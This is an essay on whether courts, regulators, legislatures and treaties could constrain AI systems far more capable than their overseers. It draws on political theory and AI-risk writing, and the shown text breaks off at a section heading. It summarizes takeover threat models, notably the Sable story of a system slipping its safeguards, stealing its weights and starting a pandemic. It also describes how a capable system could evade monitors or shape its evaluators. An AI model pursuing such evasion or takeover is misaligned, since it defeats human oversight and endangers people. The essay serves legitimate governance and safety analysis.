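# Can institutional checks constrain AI systems far more capable than their overseers?

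## What checks and balances need in order to work

An institutional check is a standing arrangement by which one body can find out, stop or punish what another body does. Examples include courts that can strike down decrees, auditors with a right to inspect accounts, legislative chambers with a veto and inspectors with a duty to visit. Locke, Montesquieu and the American founders developed the modern theory of such checks for kings, parliaments and officials, and later generations extended the practice to companies and expert agencies. In all these cases, people restrained other people or organisations of people. Researchers in AI governance now ask whether such checks could also restrain AI systems far more capable than their overseers. If they could not, human safety would depend on the goals those systems happened to have.

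Suppose a safety board of a dozen people has the legal power to approve or stop the release of new AI systems. A company brings it a system that designs drugs, writes software and advises governments, and the board asks for evidence that the system is safe. Much of the evidence comes from tests that the system can recognise as tests, and the company has analysed the results with software that the system wrote. The system can interpret this evidence better than the board can, and it can predict better than the members themselves what each of them doubts and what would settle those doubts. The members can still say no, but it is uncertain whether they would know when to say it, whether they would say it soon enough, and whether it would change anything.

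An overseer is any person, body or AI system with the task of checking an agent, and here it is the board. The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds its overseer in the skills that matter for the check. Being better than the board's members at finding or hiding flaws in a safety argument adds to the gap, while being better at chess does not. Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition includes organisations because a board could hire better advisers if the system were only cleverer than its members. An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct match what its designers or society intend, and "alignment" also refers to the technical work of achieving this. The board is needed because its members cannot assume that the system is aligned.

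Checks on human power have relied on three conditions. Overseers were comparable in strength to the agent they checked, they had time to notice a violation and respond, and the agent depended on other people to get anything done.

### Comparable strength

Thomas Hobbes started his account of politics from a rough natural equality. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he granted that some people are visibly stronger or quicker than others, but he thought no difference was large enough to make anybody safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest "by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". He thought minds were even more equal, because prudence is only experience, and equal time gives all people an equal amount of it. Hobbes used this equality to argue for an undivided sovereign, not for checks. But it also explains why people would accept restraint, since those who can hurt each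 other have a reason to agree on rules. His point about minds looks fragile once one party can run as thousands of copies and pool what each has learned, because that party then gains far more experience than others do in the same time.

In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered what happens without equality of power. He imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never resist or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He wrote that we would owe these creatures humanity but not justice, and that they could have no property rights against us. Our "compassion and kindness" would be the only check on what we did to them. The question of whether institutions could constrain a superintelligence is more or less whether people would end up in the same position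 as these creatures.

Hume's condition, though, covers only beings "incapable of all resistance", and many weaker parties can offer some resistance. A few lines later he remarks that men, when united, have the bodily force to keep women in subjection, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy". On his account, strength belongs to alliances as much as to individuals, and the weaker side can sometimes break up the stronger alliance.

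In Federalist 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed United States constitution, James Madison sought to keep the branches of government roughly equal by giving the officers of each both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He expected the legislature to predominate in a republic, so he recommended splitting it into two chambers and strengthening the weaker executive. Similarly, developers can have several AI systems monitor one another, and overseers can strengthen themselves with AI tools of their own. But Madison could divide the legislature before it had any power, an advantage that may not last with AI.

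### Why parity is collective

Some states stay within the limits on their power even though no single citizen is as powerful as the state. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) explained how this can happen by treating the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens.

His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler stays in power as long as at least one group backs him. He moves first, and either respects the rights of both groups or violates those of one, for instance by confiscating B's property. Each group then decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to challenge him or acquiesce. If both challenge him, he loses power and the confiscation fails. If only one does, he stays in power with the other's support, and the challengers end up worse off than if they had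 acquiesced.

Suppose the confiscation would take 3 units from B, and each group that challenges it loses 1 unit. If both groups challenge, they stop the confiscation and B loses only 1 unit. B loses 4 if it challenges alone and 3 if it submits, so it should resist only if it thinks the chance that A will join is above one in three. But the confiscation takes nothing from A, and A would lose 1 unit by joining. In a single round, A therefore stays out, B foresees this and submits, and the ruler keeps the property. He can make this outcome more secure by giving A some of the proceeds.

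Repetition changes this calculation, because if A stands aside today, B has no reason to help when the ruler comes for A tomorrow. By standing aside, A avoids losing 1 now but risks losing 3 later, so A does better by joining B whenever it thinks the chance of being next, discounted for delay, exceeds one in three. A ruler who expects both groups to reason this way does not attempt the confiscation. The limit is then self-enforcing, meaning that keeping to it serves the ruler's own interest. This outcome is not guaranteed, because there is also an equilibrium (a situation in which no party can do better by changing course alone) where the ruler preys on B forever with A's support. Weingast thought the asymmetries among citizens would be hard to resolve without central direction.

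A and B can escape this problem by agreeing on what counts as a violation. If A considers a tax lawful and B considers it theft, A will stand aside, however much it values its own future protection. Both outcomes occurred in England in the 1680s. Charles II moved against the strongholds of the Whigs, and the Tories largely went along with him. When James II alienated the Tories as well, leaders from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed the royal acts that Parliament regarded as illegal. Weingast himself applied the model to this episode, and *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) uses it again as a main example of how constitutions often form out of crises.

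Later work has filled in what this agreement requires. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argued that when ordinary people punish by withdrawing cooperation or damaging a reputation, they need a shared scheme for deciding which acts are punishable, and an institution that can state it in a stable, open, universal and clear form. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argued that citizens each see different signs of how well the government is doing, which makes it hard for them to mount a credible threat of protest. An electoral calendar helps because everybody can see when a ruler has cancelled the vote. By the same logic, a rule such as "no release without the board's signature" is more useful than a rule that systems must behave safely, even if the vaguer rule is closer to what people care about. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic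 Power* (2025) applies the argument to algorithmic decisions and distinguishes this kind of coordination from an individual's right to contest a decision. Someone who resists alone will probably be punished or ignored.

A and B can therefore restrain Weingast's ruler only by acting together, because he is stronger than either alone but not stronger than both combined. The safety board is in the same position. Its dozen members are no match for the company, let alone the system, so their refusal counts only if judges, the company's engineers and the operators of its data centres all treat a release without approval as a violation and act accordingly. This is more hopeful than a contest between the system and the board alone, but a very capable adversary would not have to defeat the coalition. It would only need to keep the members from agreeing that a violation had occurred.

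### Dependence

If we change one assumption in the model, so that the ruler keeps power whether or not anybody backs him, a joint challenge no longer topples him. B then loses 4 if it resists and 3 if it submits, whatever A does. A loses 1 if it joins the challenge and nothing if it stays out. Both groups therefore acquiesce, even if the constitution clearly defines the violation and every citizen sees that the ruler has committed it. Only the ruler's own preferences can prevent confiscation, as in Hume's case.

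Human rulers have always needed people to pay taxes, obey orders and fight. Madison called dependence on the people "the primary control on the government" and counted the separation of powers among the "auxiliary precautions". *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) treats the degree of dependence as a variable, measured by the size of the winning coalition, the smallest set of people whose support keeps a leader in office. Leaders with large coalitions put more effort into effective public policy, while those with small ones concentrate on private rewards for their few supporters and provide less for everyone else. Even the narrowest dictatorship needs somebody, so there is no historical case of a coalition of zero, but the pattern suggests that a ruler who needed no one would do even less for the public.

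Rose Hadshar, who studies how AI might concentrate power at the research organisation Forethought, expects AI to remove much of this dependence. In an interview recorded in December 2025, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country now needs a great many other people to cooperate, which limits how extreme a project can be. A small group with a large enough AI workforce could do without them. She also compares governments funded by the AI sector to autocracies funded by oil, since both have less reason to care about citizens whose taxes they don't need. Hadshar is mainly describing people who command AI systems, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an AI system acting for itself, provided that it could run its power stations, chip factories and repairs without human labour. Whether it could is a factual question that cannot be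 determined from the model.

A ruler's dependence on people also gives them something to offer him in return for his restraint. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, which reviews the economic literature on self-enforcing constitutions, includes among their conditions that the constitution reflect an exchange from which rulers and citizens both gain. If a ruler can replace people, they lose their side of this exchange as well as their means of resistance.

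### Overseers who know less than the experts

Overseers don't need to be as clever as the agents they oversee, and in practice they seldom are. Members of the US Congress know far less pharmacology than the staff of the drug regulator and far less reactor physics than the staff of the nuclear regulator. Congress still constrains both agencies. It sets their budgets, which it can cut without being able to check a dose calculation. The Senate confirms their heads, committees call rival experts to testify, and people hurt by the agencies' decisions come forward to complain.

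McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways legislators find out what agencies are doing, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. With fire alarms, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. The article argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that scholars who saw few patrols had wrongly concluded that it neglected oversight.

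Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints from people who have been harmed, requires little expertise. A farmer whose well has gone bad doesn't need to understand the chemistry of the pesticide that the agency approved, and the legislator who hears him only needs to judge whether the complaint deserves an answer. But somebody must feel the harm, connect it with the decision that caused it and be free to speak, and the legislator must have grounds to believe the complaint. If an AI system's misconduct hurt nobody until it was far advanced, legislators would have no complaint to respond to before then.

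Scholars disagree about how well these methods constrain human experts. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described two camps. One assumes that bureaucrats systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that to delegate is to abdicate. The other points to the extent of legislative oversight and assumes that it is enough. The history of regulation does not fully support either camp, but it does show that a check can work even when the overseer knows less about the subject than the expert.

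Whether the lesson extends to superintelligence depends on what the overseen party is better at. A reactor physicist knows more physics than the senator who questions her, but no more about hearings, budgets and allies, and very often less. The senator therefore keeps the advantage in oversight itself, and other physicists can check her physics. A superintelligence would by definition exceed its overseers in both the subject and the politics of oversight, and no human expert would be its equal. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that delegation to experts works because those who delegate can monitor and assess the experts and revoke their authority, and that theorists of governance have tacitly assumed minds of comparable power on both sides. Revoking authority seems the most robust of these three powers. Dismissing an official or switching off a machine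 doesn't require understanding what the official or the machine knows, although deciding when to do it does.

### Time to notice and respond

Most checks act after something has gone wrong. Auditors read last year's accounts, appeals can take years, and voters wait for the next election. Such delays are tolerable as long as overseers can notice a transgression, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm becomes irreversible. Overseers have usually had enough time, because the officials and companies they oversee are also slowed by meetings, memoranda and recruitment.

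Institutions can also give overseers more time. An injunction freezes a dispute until a judge can hear it, and a rule of prior approval, like the one behind the safety board, delays a dangerous act until overseers have reviewed it. If the board takes six months to decide, only money and patience are lost. After the board approves a system, it no longer has this protection and must catch any problems it missed with the system already running.

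Hadshar told Qureshi that existing checks "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds and human capability levels", and she thinks it is unclear whether they will carry over to AI. She does not claim that they will certainly fail, and some of her proposals are meant to speed them up, such as giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI systems.

Speed is hard to separate from the other two conditions. A ruler who needs an army has to give orders that thousands of people hear, and some of them talk, so his dependence on soldiers also gives his opponents time. That time lets scattered opponents find one another and form a coalition, which is where their strength comes from. An agent that needed no soldiers would face no threat of mutiny, and its opponents would also get less warning, which would make it harder for them to combine.

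### Five positions

People take five main positions on whether checks could constrain AI systems much more capable than their overseers, and they differ mainly over which of these conditions would survive. The most pessimistic is that no institution can constrain a superintelligence, because an agent that out-thinks every overseer will get around any check, so only its goals can keep people safe. Others argue that capability is not the same as power, and that ordinary laws, markets and regulators can manage advanced AI as they have managed earlier technologies. Some rely on incentives, arguing that law can bind even a far stronger agent as long as that agent gains more from a shared legal order than from breaking it. Another group expects institutions to keep up by using AI systems themselves to inspect, argue, monitor and respond. Others think checks matter most in the period before superintelligence,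 when AI systems can already do great harm but cannot yet defeat well-built oversight.

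## The view that no institution can hold a superintelligence

People who hold the most pessimistic of the five positions have no special complaint about courts or auditors. They think any limit on a far more capable agent will fail, whether it is a law, a locked server room or an off switch. They reason from two premises to a conclusion:

1. Above some capability gap, an agent can defeat every limit that its overseers place on its options.
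2. Some AI systems will pass that gap.
3. From then on, people's safety depends on what those systems want.

The conclusion holds whether or not such systems would be hostile. A superintelligence might obey the safety board, but the board's refusal would then work only because the system complied, and the board could do nothing if the system stopped complying.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, since someone who doubts that AI systems will pass the gap this century can still ask whether checks would hold if they did. On a modest reading, the premise means only that each limit would fail against some agent. This is easy to accept but proves little, because overseers can change the limits. The conclusion needs the stronger claim that real systems could reach a gap above which no limit works, including limits that overseers invent later with better tools. Even this claim has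 an exception, because a computer sealed in a vault, with no way to send anything out, could probably contain any program. But nobody would pay for a system they couldn't use, so the premise has to be about systems whose advice people read and act on.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His central term, a decisive strategic advantage, means a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

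Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might gain a large enough lead to form what he called a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the highest level. Parliaments and courts might still meet, but they could not overrule the superintelligence. He also argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can't count on a very intelligent system to have goals that suit us.

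The philosopher John Danaher explains Bostrom's two kinds of precaution in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014). Capability control limits what a system can do, so that it poses no threat whatever its goals. Motivation selection gives it goals that are benevolent or at least harmless. Nearly all institutional checks are forms of capability control. Bostrom held that developers must have their precautions in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards, according to a discussion of his book at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the system could have a decisive strategic advantage. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a reconstruction of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, attributes a stronger claim to his ninth chapter, that only motivation selection has a chance of preventing a takeover. This is very close to the pessimists' conclusion, but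 it leaves open whether good goals would be enough without institutions.

The usual historical comparison is with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States could in theory have used this monopoly to make itself an unchallengeable world government. It chose not to, so the case is more an example of a country restraining itself than of an institutional check constraining it.

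It is also doubtful that the advantage was decisive. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argued that the Soviet Union, having survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, would probably have survived losing a few cities. Another thought the Americans would have refused a gamble with even odds of hegemony and destruction, but that an AI system without their aversion to risk might accept it. KatjaGrace remarked that a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have taken over the world, even if the country could have. An AI system inside a company would at first be more like that group than like the country.

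In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a decisive advantage depends on speed and surprise. Responding to the example of a team with a billion-dollar budget whose productivity rises 10,000-fold, he said the team would still have only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A project that began with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of these increases to reach the same size. Christiano also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect it. On this account, overseers lose mainly because they respond too late, so the first premise depends on the pace of progress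 as well as the size of the capability gap.

### The city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they discuss legal restraints by imagining a city whose founders give all the big decisions to ordinary mice. The mice choose among policies by running over a board with the options written on it. The law gives the mice most of the city's property and requires the human residents to obey them and to use the property for the mice's benefit.

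Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power. They don't claim to know when the humans would take over or what form of government would follow. They think it is enough for their prediction that the arrangement is out of equilibrium, because the mice could not defend their legal power against the humans who are supposed to obey them. They grant that such a prediction is not certain.

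The city meets none of the three conditions from the previous section. Even together, the mice are too weak to punish a violation, and the humans don't depend on them for anything. More time would not help the mice, because they can't tell whether anyone has carried out their decisions.

Some human cases seem to point the other way. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and powerful adults obeyed orders in his name, but his mother and Cardinal Mazarin did the governing. That is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect for the mice. The courtiers also knew that the boy would grow up and might remember how they had treated him, whereas the mice would never become more capable.

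A better counterexample might be the nature reserve, since people do protect land for animals that could never defend it. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to this too. They note that humans give other species only the protections that human values call for, such as the limited laws on pets and ecosystems, and that nobody respected the property rights of the dodo. If the city of mice did last, it would be because its human residents cared about mice or about keeping their word. The mice would then be safe because of what the humans wanted, which is the pessimists' conclusion again. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that several AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours.)

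The example therefore makes it very plausible that legal authority has no practical force beyond some gap in capability. It is much weaker evidence about where that gap lies. Unlike mice, humans would start out able to read, build power stations and design the AI system that is meant to obey them. The comparison assumes that we would be as helpless as mice, which opponents of the first premise dispute.

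### Predicting the loss without predicting the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use an example from chess to explain why they expect an AI system to get past armies, regulators and engineers, even though nobody can predict exactly how. Predicting the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 requires being at least as good at chess as it is, but anybody can predict that it will win. They think the same holds for a system that steers events in the world. The more capable it is, the harder its actions are to foresee, and the easier it is to foresee that it will get what it is after.

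AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes this as the difference between "hard calls" and "easy calls". The book contains a detailed story of a takeover, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the story is not a prediction. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) warns against the related mistake of concluding from our ignorance of the details that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones.

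Proponents of this view are right that a person can know he will lose without knowing how. A chess beginner would be wrong to demand Stockfish's winning plan before believing that he will lose. But that prediction is safe because Stockfish has played a huge number of games, all under fixed rules and with both sides starting from the same position. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between superintelligences and civilisations.

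The equal start matters a great deal. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses the example of AlphaZero, a chess program with an estimated Elo rating of about 3,500. A grandmaster is rated about 2,500. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a player rated 1,000 points higher should score about 99.7 per cent. By one estimate, a pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so a queen would be worth about 2,000. Without its queen, AlphaZero would therefore play at about 1,500, which is 1,000 points below the grandmaster.

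This is a calculation, not a match result, and it may well exaggerate the handicap. The value of a pawn between well-matched players may not scale up to a queen, and a program trained to play from behind could set traps that a human would miss. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal recalls playing as a child against a much stronger father who gave up his queen. This gave titotal a chance, but titotal still lost many of the games through blunders.

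In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with most of the resources, since they control the factories, the armies and the electricity supply. But they might hand over many of these during the conflict, because a system that runs a factory well makes its owner money.

Chess is also unusual in that both players can see the whole position. A comment in the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* compares acting in the world to controlling a chaotic process, where greater intelligence helps on average over a long time but may not decide a single contest. Even somebody far cleverer than a meteorologist would struggle to predict the weather a year ahead. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports their partial answer. They expect a superintelligence to over-engineer its technology so that it works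 despite any remaining uncertainty. But over-engineering takes time and materials, and an agent trying to avoid notice may be short of both.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects instead that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their premise by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist, for example, can understand markets without directing them. If "superintelligent" means "able to steer the world past any opposition", the first premise is true by definition, and the remaining question is whether anybody could build such a system. If it means only "far better than people at cognitive tasks", Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that this skill would be enough to overcome opposition.

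The chess example therefore answers the demand for a detailed plan, but it doesn't show how large an advantage a superintelligence would need against opponents who start with more resources.

### Whether a takeover would succeed

One of Kraus's main criticisms of the book, in the legal and security publication Lawfare, is that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that a misaligned system would succeed if it tried to take over. In their story, a system called Sable gets round its safeguards, secretly steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that people could have stopped Sable at several points. Researchers could have taken it seriously when Sable began to think in a language they couldn't interpret. The company could have guarded the weights better, and the laboratories could have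 tightened their security. Cheap language models could have read Sable's memories, emails and other output for signs of a plot.

Kraus also doubts that a system only moderately better than people could quickly invent the microscopic self-replicating factories that appear later in the story. By then, he adds, there might be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents could coordinate among themselves and leave humans out. Kraus thinks alignment might be easier than they believe, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion.

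A defender of the first premise could answer that closing the gaps in one story does not help, because Sable would have chosen another route. This is a good answer if there are very many routes and the system can find them faster than people can close them. If there are only a few, each safeguard that Kraus suggests makes success less likely, and a system that could fail has to consider what would happen to it if it did. His suggestions are most convincing for systems not far above human ability, which institutions might still be able to constrain. Researchers have begun to measure how oversight weakens as the difference in ability grows, but so far only with systems well short of superintelligence.

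These arguments do not justify much confidence in either direction. MIRI reports that its research leaders would put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. The mice and chess examples cannot support a number that high, because neither shows how large an advantage is needed. But Kraus does not claim to have shown that checks would hold. He thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

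### Accountability under a radical gap

Rost uses political theory to argue for a related conclusion, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone seizing power. He imagines an AI system that holds a limited public office, for example to verify compliance with a treaty. A constitution defines its powers, human institutions can override or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. He asks whether people could hold it to account.

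He adopts a scheme from the political scientist Mark Bovens in which accountability has three parts. Transparency means outsiders can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means it must justify its decisions to some forum, such as a parliamentary committee. Sanctionability means somebody can impose consequences when it performs badly.

Central banks show how these parts can work separately. A bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies before the legislature, and politicians control appointments. Evasive minutes make oversight harder, but legislators can still compare inflation with the target, question the governor with help from their own economists, and choose somebody else when the term ends.

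Under what Rost calls a radical gap, all three parts weaken together because each needs an overseer who can judge the system independently. Overseers can't use the system's published reasoning if they don't understand it, and they can't tell a good justification from a bad one at a hearing. They can still threaten sanctions, but they don't know when to apply them, and the system may be able to evade them.

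In a hypothetical example where three checks each catch four out of five violations, all three miss the same violation only once in 125 cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if they fail independently, but once in five if they all fail for the same reason. Adding a fourth check that needs the same kind of judgment would not help.

Overseers might try to manage without that judgment by relying on results, as legislators do with inflation, or by setting a term that ends automatically. Rost thinks a radically superior system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to evaluate it, and that people might be unable to work out what would have happened without it. His example of fixed terms is the Roman dictators, who received emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned soon after resolving a crisis in 458 BC, on the traditional account within sixteen days of his appointment. But Rost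 points out that such men lived among people who could enforce the expectation that they would step down. An automatic term removes the need to decide when the system has misbehaved, but somebody must still be able to make the system stop.

Rost assesses the arrangement on six dimensions, including accountability. He finds structural failures in four of them, meaning failures that would persist no matter how people built the system.

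| Dimension | Problem under a radical gap | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the reasons for decisions, even with full access to them | Structural, needs new theory |
| Non-domination | The system could interfere arbitrarily in people's lives, even if it never does | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest level that can do so effectively) | Good performance attracts more and more tasks to the system | Structural, design might fix it |
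| Institutional resilience | Everything depends on a single system | Structural, design might fix it |
| Accountability | Transparency, answerability and sanctions weaken together | Contingent on technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Nobody has shown how to make a system accept limits that it could overcome | Contingent, but contested |

Designers might fix the two problems in the middle of the table with familiar methods. Several AI systems could check one another, so that one system's failure wouldn't bring down everything, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of each mandate. Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination are harder, because theorists have never had to explain what it means to justify a decision to people who can't understand the reasons, or how people could contest the decisions of an agent that far outperforms them. He concedes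 that legitimacy would become a technical problem too if better tools could make the reasoning understandable.

Oddly, accountability is not among the four structural failures, though it is where Rost's argument bears most directly on institutional checks. Rost admits that "contingent" may understate the problem, since the joint weakening comes from the gap itself. Legitimacy concerns whether such a system would have the right to govern, and people might be able to switch it off even without a satisfactory answer to that question.

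Rost takes his standards from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand and contest decisions, and applies them to a system he defines as beyond human understanding, which invites the charge that his result is circular. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the standard of accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. He also says he has made his democratic commitments explicit so that readers can ask in each case whether the fault lies with the arrangement or with the theory.

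His reply shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't remove a second circularity. Rost calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough to sustain the usual mechanisms, so those mechanisms fail under a radical gap by definition. He adds an explanation of why they would fail together, but leaves open how large the gap would have to be before this happened.

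Rost's paper is also a single-author preprint, and he considers only one AI system, in a governing role. The concerns about subsidiarity would apply less directly to a company's AI product because it has no public mandate, although its overseers would still need to judge and correct it. Rost acknowledges that several systems checking one another could change his results on resilience and non-domination. But his assumption of minimal alignment makes his case stronger, because a system with hostile goals would be even harder to hold to account.

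### A check on the builders

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, at least not with present knowledge. They propose an international treaty that would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a version of this plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and prohibits dangerous research, including research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Verification is central to the plan because the members would not trust each other. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

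This ban is itself an institutional check, since it would let some bodies find out what others were doing and stop them. But it would apply to humans, before the dangerous system existed, so the three conditions from the previous section could still hold. States would be restraining other states and companies of comparable strength, inspectors would have time to act during a training run, and developers would depend on chips that other people make. Pessimists about controlling a superintelligence can consistently place great hopes in institutions, because they accept the first premise and try to make the second one false.

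Proposals to prevent superintelligence still depend on institutions performing unusually well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Cold War and ozone depletion as dangers that humanity managed, but Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The Reason article objects that a complete ban on a general-purpose technology, enforced by militarised international bodies, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

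Uncertainty about where the critical gap lies weakens any confident prediction that the next generation of systems will defeat every check. It also makes waiting for proof risky, because the first clear evidence that a system had passed the gap might be an irreversible failure. A cautious treaty would therefore have to draw its line well below the point of danger, and its members would give up some systems that would have been safe. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Somebody would have to decide when that was, and developers who wanted to resume would have a strong incentive to say the time had already come.

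## The view that capability is not power and ordinary institutions suffice

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they think that treating it as a potential superintelligence leads to bad policy.

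They present this as a worldview and as the median outcome, and they put no probability on it. The world they describe has AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after it. Since they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, they see no need to plan further. They think ordinary institutions will be adequate for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan. They don't claim that these institutions could constrain a superintelligence, and they think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

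### Two places to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared loss of control into two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, meaning the ability to modify their environment, and growing power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which leaves two ways to intervene. People can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or they can make sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have little hope for the first approach, so they focus on the second, alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view and focus on limiting the power that AI systems gain.

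A system that designs drugs might be the best chemist in the world and still be unable to make anything until somebody gives it a budget, an account with a supplier and access to a laboratory. People decide whether to grant each of these, and a law can forbid, license or record their decisions. Courts and inspectors have always worked this way. They can deny an official access to public money even though they can't make him well-meaning.

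The pessimists would reply that a sufficiently capable system doesn't need to be given power, because it can break into the laboratory's computers or talk an employee into helping. If so, people don't control whether capability turns into power. To answer this, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that AI systems won't become that much more capable than the people who control their access.

### Whether AI will outstrip people who use it

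Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. They suggest that we are already "superintelligent" by the standards of people who had none of these. They regard AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense in which the system alone is the more intelligent of the two.

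This is partly true by definition, since any improvement in AI also improves the team that uses it, but it leaves open who is in charge of the team. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A regulator who always deferred to her AI adviser would be part of a very capable team, but she would not be a check on the adviser. The comparison supports their case only if people still contribute something, or have good reason to trust the adviser.

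Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on contributing because they think chess is unusual in how much it rewards fast calculation. Where speed is essential, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in control of the whole. In many other fields, including forecasting and persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor think chance sets a minimum level of error that no skill can remove, and that trained people already perform close to it, so an AI system can't do much better. There are probably exceptions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) points out that language models now solve important open problems in mathematics, where nobody had reason to think people were near such a limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that fields where AI can far outperform people are relatively few.

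They also expect institutions to have plenty of time. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but companies must turn them into products, and workers and organisations must then learn to use them. After Edison's first central power station, factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and work around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, and sometimes for good reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

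If this is right, overseers still have time to notice and respond, which is the second of the three conditions on which checks have relied. But the evidence concerns whole economies. A single AI company can give its own systems wide access to its computers long before hospitals or law firms have changed their habits, and this would barely change an average across all workers.

### Controls between full trust and constant approval

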